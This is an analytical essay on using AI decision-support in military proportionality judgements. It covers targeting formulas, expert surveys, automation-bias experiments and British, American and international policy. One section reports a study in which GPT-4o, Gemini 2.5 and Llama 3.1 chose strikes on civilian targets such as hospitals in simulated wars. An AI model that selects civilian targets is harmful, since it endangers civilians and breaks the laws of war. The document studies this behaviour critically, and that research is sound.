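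where *IH* is the incidental harm to civilians, *MA* is the military advantage, and *p* is the highest acceptable ratio between them. If an attack scores 3 for harm and 10 for advantage, the ratio is 0.3. The attack is legal if *p* is 0.4 and illegal if *p* is 0.2. Kwik and colleagues leave *p* open. It does the same job as *V*, the number of deaths a commander would accept for certain success.

People also supply the scores for harm and advantage. In the proposed system, one module lists the possible attacks and another predicts their results. Human annotators score a sample of these results on each value at stake, such as military advantage or the lives of civilians, and a model learns from their scores how to score new results. The annotators therefore matter as much to the outcome as whoever sets *p*. If they all doubled their scores for advantage, every ratio would halve, and some attacks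 that had failed the test would pass even though the legal threshold hadn't changed.

The other formulas contain choices that are easier to miss. One turns the duty to minimise harm into a rule to choose the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose one way of attacking a target has a 0.3 chance of success and two expected deaths, and another has a 0.9 chance and four expected deaths. If advantage is the chance of success, the ratios are about 6.7 and 4.4, so the software selects the attack that is expected to kill more people. It makes this choice automatically, whereas a commander would have to argue for it, perhaps on the grounds that the law requires only feasible precautions.

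An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success and no expected deaths has a ratio of zero, so it ranks above any attack that would harm someone. Kwik and colleagues include a separate filter that removes attacks too weak to meet the commander's goals, which would solve the problem if the commander set them sensibly. The formulas also contain simple mistakes. The ratio formula accepts only an attack whose ratio is strictly lower than all the others, so if two tie for the lowest, it rejects both. Another formula covers the duty to choose the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage. As printed, it also selects a target when the advantages differ, although the duty doesn't apply then.

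A programmer could correct these slips quickly. They matter because the duties involved are the easy ones, which mostly require comparing options.

The design usefully separates the learned parts, which predict and score, from the legal tests, which anyone can read. After a bad strike, an investigator could see that the system had scored the advantage at 10 and the harm at 3, and could ask whose judgement those scores reflected. That is much better than a single network that outputs only "lawful". Kwik and colleagues did not build or test the system, and say they aimed to show that it is possible "purely from a programming perspective". They largely succeed, because once someone has supplied the scores and *p*, the remaining arithmetic is simple.

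### A simulated proportionality score

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate an officer and an AI system that learn from each other while assessing a planned cyberattack. The attack would disable an enemy air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour, but could also cut hospital data links and shipping controls.

The model tracks six quantities, each with a starting value: the officer's expertise (0.50), the AI system's competence (0.40), their shared awareness of the situation (0.25), the officer's trust in the system (0.40), the system's authority (0.20) and the officer's mental workload (0.30). Uncertainty about the environment is 0.35. Equations then change the six quantities over a simulated hour. The resulting proportionality score is positive for 44 per cent of that hour. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the attack fails the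 legal test and that the team should delay, abandon or replan it.

The paper gives no source for any of the starting values. Whoever wrote the program had to choose how many disrupted hospital links would outweigh an hour without air defences, but readers can't tell what number they chose, because the paper doesn't print the equations for military advantage, collateral damage or the score.

One equation they do print shows how much depends on such choices. The system's authority changes at the rate

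$$0.45 \times \text{trust} + 0.35 \times \text{awareness} - 0.25 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

At the starting values this is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18, so authority rises. As long as awareness stays at or above its starting level and uncertainty stays at 0.35, authority can't fall unless trust drops below zero. Yet Maathuis and Cools report that authority collapses when trust does, and they attribute the collapse to an uncertainty of 0.35, its starting value. Perhaps awareness also fell, or the program contains safeguards that the printed equation omits.

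In the model, military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI system has, so the advantage of the attack falls sharply when the officer stops trusting the software. This is strange, because disabling the air defences would be worth just as much to the pilots no matter who planned the attack. The simulation may be useful for thinking about trust and workload in a team, but it provides no evidence about whether the attack would be proportionate.

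### Do experts agree?

If nobody can derive the exchange rate, a model might learn it from people who make or study such judgements, but only if they broadly agree. The best evidence that they don't comes from *Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020), an experiment that tested legal and moral experts, military officers and members of the public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), an earlier report in Hebrew, gives the details.

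The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small air base, and learned that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Those who considered the target legitimate were then asked how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. They could answer none, almost any number, a particular number, or that they couldn't give a reasoned answer.

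The table covers those who gave a specific number. The median is the middle answer, and the range contains the middle half of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters, median | Headquarters, range | Air base, median | Air base, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

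A quarter of these academics would accept 500 deaths or more to destroy the headquarters, and another quarter would accept no more than 50. Neither the academics' field nor the officers' combat experience explained the spread. Nationality explained some of it, since Americans tended to accept more deaths and disagreed more with one another. Statman and colleagues proposed that a group's judgements are reasonably reliable if the middle half of its answers spans a range no wider than the median. They found no group of experts that met this standard for either target, even after they separated Americans from the rest. Non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times.

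The experts did agree about some things. Few chose extreme answers, and on average they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. An earlier experiment with 331 lawyers and legal academics, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, also found that judgements about targeted killings varied with relevant facts. So experts seem to know which facts should raise or lower the acceptable number of deaths, but not what that number should be.

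Some of the disagreement may be about facts. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who responded to the Hebrew report, suggests that participants probably had different ideas of how much military advantage each attack would bring. Real military staff could discuss that and perhaps settle it. The experiment can't distinguish this factual disagreement from disagreement about the value of lives. But the table may also understate how much participants disagreed. Only 361 of the 1,483 gave a number for the headquarters, and the table leaves out everyone who answered "none" or "almost any number".

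The lawyers Blank, Corn and Jensen, quoted in Opinio Juris' *So How Do We Assess Proportionality?* (2015), object to using surveys because they replace commanders' "expert, hard-earned judgment" with public perception. That is a fair criticism of a poll of the public, but the officers in this experiment didn't agree with one another either.

### What a model would learn from them

Suppose engineers trained a model on the academics' answers about the headquarters. If they trained it to minimise the square of its errors, a common choice, it would learn the average answer, 2,027 deaths, which is pulled up by a few enormous answers. If they minimised the absolute size of its errors instead, it would learn the median, 125. An engineer could therefore change the acceptable number of deaths by a factor of 16 with one line of code, without ever having thought about the law of war.

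The choice of annotators also matters. At least half the academics in the table would label as acceptable an attack on the headquarters with 100 expected deaths, and at least half the officers would label it excessive. The labelling form can also affect the result. First reading that the attack would kill 30 civilians shifted the academics' answers, although Statman and colleagues found no such effect among officers. These problems would also affect the annotators in Kwik and colleagues' design.

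Court judgments won't fill the gap. Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who responded to the report, says that the few people international courts have convicted over proportionality had also failed to take precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone solely because the harm was excessive.

A model trained on such answers could still flag unusual decisions, as could a survey of commanders. For the air base, at least three-quarters of the academics and officers in the table would accept 10 deaths, and at least three-quarters would refuse 150. The model could flag a proposal to risk 150 lives as one that most experts would reject. For numbers in between, it could show that the experts disagree.

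Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that the team had hoped experts would supply the missing coefficient relating military value to civilian deaths, "but they couldn't". A philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, doubts that experts can give practical guidance on such numbers and turns to virtue ethics, which focuses on the decision-maker's character. Cohen would rather examine the process, such as whether the commander gathered intelligence, gave warnings and investigated afterwards. Staff, investigators and software can all check those things.

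### Language models in a simulated war

A large language model does not need a list of scores or an explicit value for *p*. Its exchange rate comes from the mixture of attitudes it absorbed in training, and nobody set it deliberately. Drinkall studied how such models choose targets.

He ran 90 simulations of an air war with three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose three actions from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds were on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

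| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.8 |

Every model attacked civilians at least sometimes, which is alarming in a tool that might propose targets. But even Llama mostly avoided civilian strikes. Each simulation involved 252 choices (six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns), and random choices would have produced 42 civilian strikes. The difference between Llama and Gemini is too large to attribute to chance, but GPT-4o's higher rate than Gemini's might be due to chance.

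Drinkall also gave each type of strike on a civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure, averaged from three real events of that type. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 deaths, one on a power station as 10, and one on a hospital as 210. The average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, which he describes as growing tolerance for harm. A few strikes can produce a rise of that size. Nine strikes on power stations average 10 deaths each, and adding one on a hospital raises the average to 30.

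These figures don't measure proportionality because they leave out military advantage. Destroying a bridge counts as 5 deaths whether it stops an invasion or achieves nothing. Deliberately attacking a hospital full of patients also breaks the rule of distinction, so there is no proportionality judgement to make. The study also had no human players to compare with the models. Drinkall acknowledges many of its limits, including the possibility that offering so many kinds of strike encouraged the models to use them.

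Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. Drinkall's method could still be useful for comparing current models. So could the method he contrasts with it, in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful orders and recorded whether they refused. An armed force choosing between two suppliers would want to know that one model attacks civilian sites four times as often as the other. It should test the exact version it plans to use, with its own instructions and safeguards.

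### Fluent and correct legal analysis

A model that picks a hospital as a target in a simulation might still write an excellent essay on why attacking hospitals is illegal. Its essay on a harder case might be just as well written, but the quality of the writing is not evidence that its conclusion is right.

Suppose a legal adviser asks a model about the ammunition depot and receives two pages that quote the treaty, describe the artillery battery that needs the shells, give the estimate of three deaths, and conclude that the harm would not be excessive. The adviser can check most of this. The model may have misquoted the treaty, used the criminal court's test of "clearly excessive" instead of "excessive", cited the Galić judgement for something the judges never decided, or overlooked that the estimate of three deaths leaves out the explosion of the ammunition. But after correcting any such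 errors, the adviser still can't look up whether three deaths are too many, and if he asks for the opposite conclusion, the model may produce an equally polished argument for it.

Researchers can test parts of a model's judgement without knowing the right answer. They could use the measures that Statman and colleagues applied to people. If expected deaths rise from three to 30 and nothing else changes, the model should not become more willing to approve the attack. If only the order of the paragraphs changes, its answer should stay the same. A model that fails these tests is unreliable, but passing them doesn't show that its judgements are right. A model that always accepts 10 deaths for the air base and 20 for the headquarters would pass, and so would one that always accepts 1,000 and 2,000.

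Language models are therefore most promising for preparing the judgement. A model can list the legally relevant factors and show which of them the target file covers. It can search for earlier cases and give the adviser the original passages. It can also check the file for missing information. For the Hawija strike, such a check might have flagged that the file did not give the quantities of explosives and that its list of collateral concerns omitted homes. A person could have confirmed both gaps within minutes, and knowing about them would have been more useful to the commander than a proportionality score based on an estimate of zero deaths.

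## What do calculated figures do to human judgement?

A language model that only prepares the judgement on the ammunition depot leaves the decision to the commander. But if he first sees an estimate of three deaths, a score for the depot's importance and a recommended weapon, this information may largely determine his judgement before he has thought about the attack himself. He can still refuse the attack if he has the time and information to disagree.

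### Dorsey's argument

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the legal scholar Dorsey (2025) warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to a numerical calculation and push aside the ethical and legal reasoning that the rule requires. A commander might then approve an attack that the figures seem to justify but that breaks the law.

Dorsey sees AI as the latest step in a long movement towards running wars by numbers. Her history begins in Vietnam, where the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System used measures such as enemy presence and government control to track progress in the countryside. Subjective ratings and manipulated data made the results a poor guide to conditions in the villages. Critics later coined the term "McNamara fallacy", after the US defence secretary of the time, for relying on what people can measure and ignoring the rest.

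Network-centric warfare followed in the late twentieth century, linking sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could act faster. After 2001, American forces attacked some people because of patterns in their behaviour, without confirming who they were. They also adopted casualty limits for strikes and software to estimate civilian harm. Dorsey thinks these limits can change what commanders consider acceptable. An officer who works under a limit of 10 deaths every day might start to see nine as normal. Taylor Woodcock, another legal scholar, similarly worries that software makes people less likely to stop and think when they otherwise would.

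This history shows that armed forces have trusted bad numbers, but not that commanders would have judged better without numbers. In Vietnam, honest reporting might have helped as much as counting less. Researchers can test Dorsey's central claim, which is about how figures affect people's thinking.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgements towards a number they have already seen, even if it is irrelevant. In 2006 the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. The average sentence was about five months among those who rolled a 3 and about eight among those who rolled a 9. In the study by Statman and colleagues, the figure of 30 deaths had a similar effect on the academics but not on the officers.

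People may also average a machine's figure with their own, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes. An officer who would have guessed that 11 people live near the depot, and then reads an estimate of three, might settle on seven. This is often sensible, because if his guesses and the software's are about equally reliable and their errors are independent, the average will usually be closer to the truth than either one. But averaging can't help him decide how many deaths would be excessive.

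Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output or to do nothing because no alert appeared. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives an example of the first mistake. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because the automated tracking and identification systems failed and units routinely relied on the automated settings. If staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, as Bloomberg's sources say, they made the second mistake.

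### Identifying friends and enemies

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, practised five times, and then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, a supposed teammate offered an identification, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing, and whether its advice was right.

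People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may think they understand it without recognising its limits. But the rates include changes that corrected a mistake, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

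Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds, in which people could check their answers against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians.

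The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The testing information made almost no difference to the civilians. It's encouraging that future officers responded to evidence of reliability. But the experiment can't show that military training was the reason, because the cadets took part in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people.

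Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure seems too high, because only about half the advice was correct, and people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes trials in which they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

People deferred much more in the experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember what the mark had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

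When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identifications 58 per cent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and 67 per cent of the time in an online one with 423. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online. The robot's human appearance made little difference. Participants still reversed their identifications in 65 per cent of disagreements with a machine that gave its advice only as text.

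Participants who were unsure had some reason to defer when the robot disagreed with them. They didn't know that its advice was random, and they couldn't look at the marks again. In the online experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task doesn't resemble real military identification. Targeting staff can often ask for another picture or phone an analyst, so the results apply best to an officer who has only the software's output and a vague memory of a briefing.

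### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with calculated figures in real legal decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. A program called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the scores and recommendation.

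The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases where the judge had not seen it and 75.5 per cent where the judge had. The use of cash bail hardly changed, rising from 25.2 to 25.6 per cent of cases.

It's harder to find out whether the decisions improved, because nobody knows what a person who received cash bail would have done if the judge had released him without payment. Randomisation gets round this problem. Take new crimes as the outcome, and call a decision wrong if the judge releases someone who then offends, or requires cash from someone who wouldn't have offended. The error rate is then

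$$\text{error rate} = R + [B - (M-R)] = 2R + B - M$$

*R* is the share of all arrested people whom the judge releases without payment and who then offend. *B* is the share who receive cash bail, and *M* is the share who would offend if the judge released everyone without payment. The term in square brackets is the share who received cash bail unnecessarily. Court records give *R* and *B*. Nobody knows *M*, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without the scores, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

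Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the program in every case would have tended to produce worse decisions, mainly because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people.

The trial is better evidence about trained officers than a game with volunteers, because a professional made decisions with real consequences. It partly supports Dorsey's concern, since the figures influenced the judge without making the decisions more accurate. But the judge did not approve the recommendations automatically, and rejected about a quarter of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review similar research and conclude that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, with judges often overriding them.

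Judges may have resisted these tools because the tools aren't very good. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools. Given one person who later misbehaved and one who didn't, the tools would give the first person the higher risk score 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Officers may find a more accurate system harder to resist. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation research that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

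Better software can reduce the total number of mistakes even if staff stop checking its output. If a system makes 10 errors in 100 cases and staff catch half of them, 5 remain. If a better system makes 2 errors in 100 cases and staff check nothing, 2 remain. This reasoning applies to questions of fact, such as how many people are in a building. But officers who have learned to trust the software's estimates may start to trust its proportionality score too.

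War also lacks some of the checks a court has. A defence lawyer can usually challenge the figures before a judge, and the court will find out if a released person misses his next hearing. The commander hears from nobody representing the families beside the depot, and he may never learn what would have happened if he had waited.

### Advice about whose lives to risk

The NATO committee asked how much danger a commander must accept for his own forces to spare civilians. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American military cadets a crude version of this question. The cadets had spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

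Participants chose among five options in an imaginary war. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about 4 million. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths after their first choice and minimising civilian deaths after their second.

Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation. After a second, opposite recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 returned to their original answer. The advice may have changed how these future officers weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' lives, but no group answered the question three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because the researchers kept asking. Changing an answer also doesn't always show poor judgement, because each recommendation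 raised a real moral consideration.

The robot and the human adviser had almost the same effect: 49 per cent of cadets changed their first answer after the robot's advice, and 48 per cent after the human's. The West Point experiment also found no significant difference between AI and human advice. A confident colonel might therefore influence a commander as much as software does. But unlike a colonel, who advises one headquarters, the same software may give the same bad advice in every headquarters that uses it.

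*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same errors after they stopped using it. An armed force that withdraws a faulty tool may therefore need to retrain the staff who used it.

### Minutes per target

If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers each work eight hours, they have 80 hours in total, or 4.8 minutes per target. That may be long enough to compare a set of coordinates with a no-strike list, but it's too short to request new drone footage, wait for it, look for civilians and weigh the expected harm against the military advantage.

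Reviewers can spend more time on difficult targets. If they give 100 difficult targets 30 minutes each, they still have two minutes for each of the other 900. But someone has to pick out the difficult ones before anyone has reviewed them. The Minab school might have been classed as easy because its file described a military building. To give every target 30 minutes, the headquarters would need 63 reviewers or a limit of 160 targets a day.

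The Israeli system known as the Gospel, which recommends targets, offers a comparison. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that its AI-assisted target production had generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year in the past. Press reports have linked his remarks to the Gospel. Ten reviewers would have 48 minutes for each target at that rate, so the figure alone doesn't show that review was superficial. It would also matter how many qualified reviewers there were and what other work they had. (Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on targets from Lavender were probably wrong.)

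Software also reduces the staff needed for targeting, but this leaves fewer people who might notice that a building is a school. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had over 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

More time won't help if reviewers have nothing to examine. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants could look at the image for as long as they wanted, and they still deferred to the AI in most disagreements. Horowitz and Kahn found that after AI advice, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase was due to time pressure.

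### What commanders lose without the figures

A commander without software may also anchor on a number, such as his own first guess, a figure from yesterday's briefing or the casualty limit in his orders, and he may be exhausted. Software can apply the same check to the ninetieth target as to the first, but if the check is wrong, it will repeat the mistake each time.

Ignoring a machine's output can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This is an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

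Dorsey accepts that decision support can sometimes help protect civilians. It might detect laundry hanging behind a building that the target file lists as empty, or calculate that attacking the depot four hours later would reduce the expected deaths from three to one without making the attack less effective. These outputs give the commander a fact to investigate and another option to consider, while a message that the attack is "87 per cent proportionate" provides neither.

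This suggests that the type of output matters more than the amount of calculation. A headquarters could use software extensively to search for civilians and compare precautions without displaying an overall proportionality score.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners and American air defences, and concludes that training, design and processes can reduce automation bias. This is plausible, but it does not establish which measures would help a commander judge proportionality.

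A range, such as "probably three deaths, but as many as 12 if the upper floor is occupied", would describe the evidence more accurately than a single figure, but none of these experiments compared the two. The West Point cadets' response to information about testing suggests that officers might use specific evidence about reliability. A general warning is probably less useful, since Holbrook and colleagues' robot told participants that it could be wrong and most still deferred to it when it disagreed with them. A range could also become an anchor, particularly if an officer remembers only its lower end.

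The evidence for recording a human judgement before showing the machine's is weaker than it might seem. Horowitz and Kahn, Holbrook and colleagues, and Tossell and colleagues asked people for an answer before giving them advice, and many still changed their answers afterwards. The experiments didn't test whether people would have deferred more without this step. A clearer benefit is that it creates a record of the software's influence. If officers reverse 200 decisions in a month and 190 of those changes are from refusing an attack to approving it, their superiors should find out why.

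A commander can't judge proportionality without some idea of the civilian harm, but he could first write down what the attack would achieve and roughly how much harm he would accept for it. If he writes "no more than two deaths" and the software's estimate is three, he has to cancel the attack, find a less harmful way to carry it out, or explain why he has changed his mind. Dorsey might object that this encourages him to think in numbers. But he would have chosen the number himself, for this target, before seeing the software's estimate.

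Half of Tossell and colleagues' cadets changed their choices after receiving advice, even though they had to explain their decisions in writing. People can easily write reasons for a conclusion they have already accepted, and a language model can write them even faster. A stricter rule would require the officer to cite at least one fact he had checked without using the software's output, for example by phoning the analyst who last watched the site. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review that found the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about outputs and verify them independently.

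**Protected time** has some experimental support, but from a very different setting. Holbrook and colleagues cite research in which measures that made people think more carefully reduced their overreliance on AI when planning healthy meals. They suggest similar measures for life-or-death decisions, such as requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing advice only when a person asks for it. These might help with a planned attack on a depot, but a ship's crew with 40 seconds to respond to a missile doesn't have time for long deliberation.

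Supervisors can also insert known errors into the queue, as airport security services do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. If reviewers approve a fictional target whose photograph clearly shows a playground, supervisors learn, without endangering anyone, that the checks aren't working. This tests whether reviewers notice facts, but not how well they judge whether harm is excessive.

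During exercises, armed forces could run a trial like the one in Wisconsin. They could give hundreds of officers the same file on the depot and randomly assign each one to see a single estimate, a range, or an estimate only after writing a first judgement. The file would omit how much ammunition the depot held. Researchers could then count how many officers in each group asked what would happen if the ammunition exploded.

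## Where do states, armed forces and humanitarian bodies draw the line?

Suppose the commander's screen shows three lines about the ammunition depot: "use the smaller bomb at midnight", "three expected civilian deaths" and "the attack is proportionate". An armed force could limit its software by reserving some decisions for people, whatever the screen shows. It could let software give information but restrict recommendations. Or it could permit a system only in conditions like those it was tested in. The table shows how each limit would apply to the three lines.

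| Boundary | "Use the smaller bomb at midnight" | "Three expected civilian deaths" | "The attack is proportionate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By task | Yes, as advice to the person who decides | Yes, as advice | Cannot replace a person's judgement |
| By type of output | No, or only with extra safeguards | Yes if a forecast counts as information | No, because it endorses the attack |
| By context | Yes, for weapons and targets like those in the tests | Yes, if testers have compared such estimates with real deaths | No, because there is no correct answer to test it against |

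A boundary based on output depends heavily on how outputs are labelled. "The attack is proportionate" reads like a description, and a supplier could market it as one, although it means the commander may attack. A boundary based on context depends on what counts as a test. A supplier might count agreement with commanders' past approvals, although some of those approvals were mistakes.

### The ICRC's position

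The ICRC draws the line mainly by task. In the observations it published with Holland Michel's report in 2024, it holds that people must make legal determinations, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive or whether a building is a lawful target, though they may use computed aids, including collateral damage estimates. The law requires commanders to assess information from all available sources, and well-designed software can help with that. But the ICRC thinks a commander who decides that a building is a military objective based solely on one system's output probably hasn't met this duty.

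The ICRC also urges particular caution, short of a ban, about tools that recommend actions or make predictions. This doesn't match the table's division between information and recommendations, because the caution also covers predictions such as "three expected civilian deaths", which the table treats as information.

The ICRC's observations aren't legally binding, though they interpret treaty and customary rules that are. But Additional Protocol I doesn't mention software. The case for reserving the decision for people rests on the treaty's wording, which places its duties on them. The US Defense Department's law of war manual similarly says that these rules impose obligations on people, not on weapons.

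Blanchard and Bruun's 2025 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, finds broad agreement that the law lets people rely on automated tools for parts of these judgements, and that this reliance has a limit. States disagree about where the limit lies.

### American policy in 2026

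A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define which levels are appropriate. Because it covers weapons, it offers little guidance on a planning tool that recommends a bomb to an officer. The directive binds department officials, and the department can amend it without approval from Congress.

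The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. The strategy requires officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, according to Defense One (2026). This leaves the law to set the limits on use. In the depot example, the law forbids excessive harm but doesn't specify what an officer must do before accepting a program's output that the harm is not excessive.

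The strategy also redefines "responsible AI" and rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". Staff can use that standard to check an answer about how far the depot is from the nearest house, but not one about whether three deaths are too many.

A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On that description, the board could waive a testing rule that exists only in departmental policy, and a boundary based on context depends on such rules. It couldn't release American forces from the law of war.

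### British policy and Asgard

The British Ministry of Defence says it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon. It also says there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). Despite the word "context", this draws the line mainly by task, because it requires people to take part without saying what they must do.

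*Killing By Code*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". A flexible phrase is useful because some decisions must be made in seconds and others can take days. But the ministry could keep that flexibility and still publish what it expects of people in each case.

The wording also leaves it unclear whether the policy on human involvement covers software that recommends targets. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop decision-support software under Asgard, a programme meant to help British forces find and strike targets faster. The contracts cover the "Decide" part of the ministry's "Sense-Decide-Effect" cycle. If Asgard recommends a target and an officer then orders an ordinary gun to fire, the policy may not apply, because no weapon has selected the target.

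Britain may loosen its policy. The government began a review of the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in February, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that defence officials are considering whether to lift requirements that people always choose the targets. One official argued that adversaries won't care about keeping a human in the loop. International lawyers cited by the Financial Times say that no British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. The defence minister Luke Pollard has told parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force, but a government can hold officers responsible for attacks they had no time to assess.

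War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls instead for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI, which is closer to drawing the line by context. In August, Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. The data could make tests much more realistic, but mainly for wars like the one in Ukraine.

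### International declarations and China

The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, an American initiative, mostly draws the line by context of use. It says states should give military AI "explicit, well-defined uses", test it rigorously within those uses, and train its users to resist automation bias. It also encourages states to consider how AI could improve civilian protection. The declaration is expressly not legally binding.

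UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution isn't binding, but much of the law it refers to is.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits have also produced only voluntary texts. The United States and about 60 other countries endorsed the 2024 summit's Blueprint for Action, but China did not. Blanchard and Bruun cite both the Blueprint and the UN resolution as evidence that states agree people can't transfer responsibility to a machine. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

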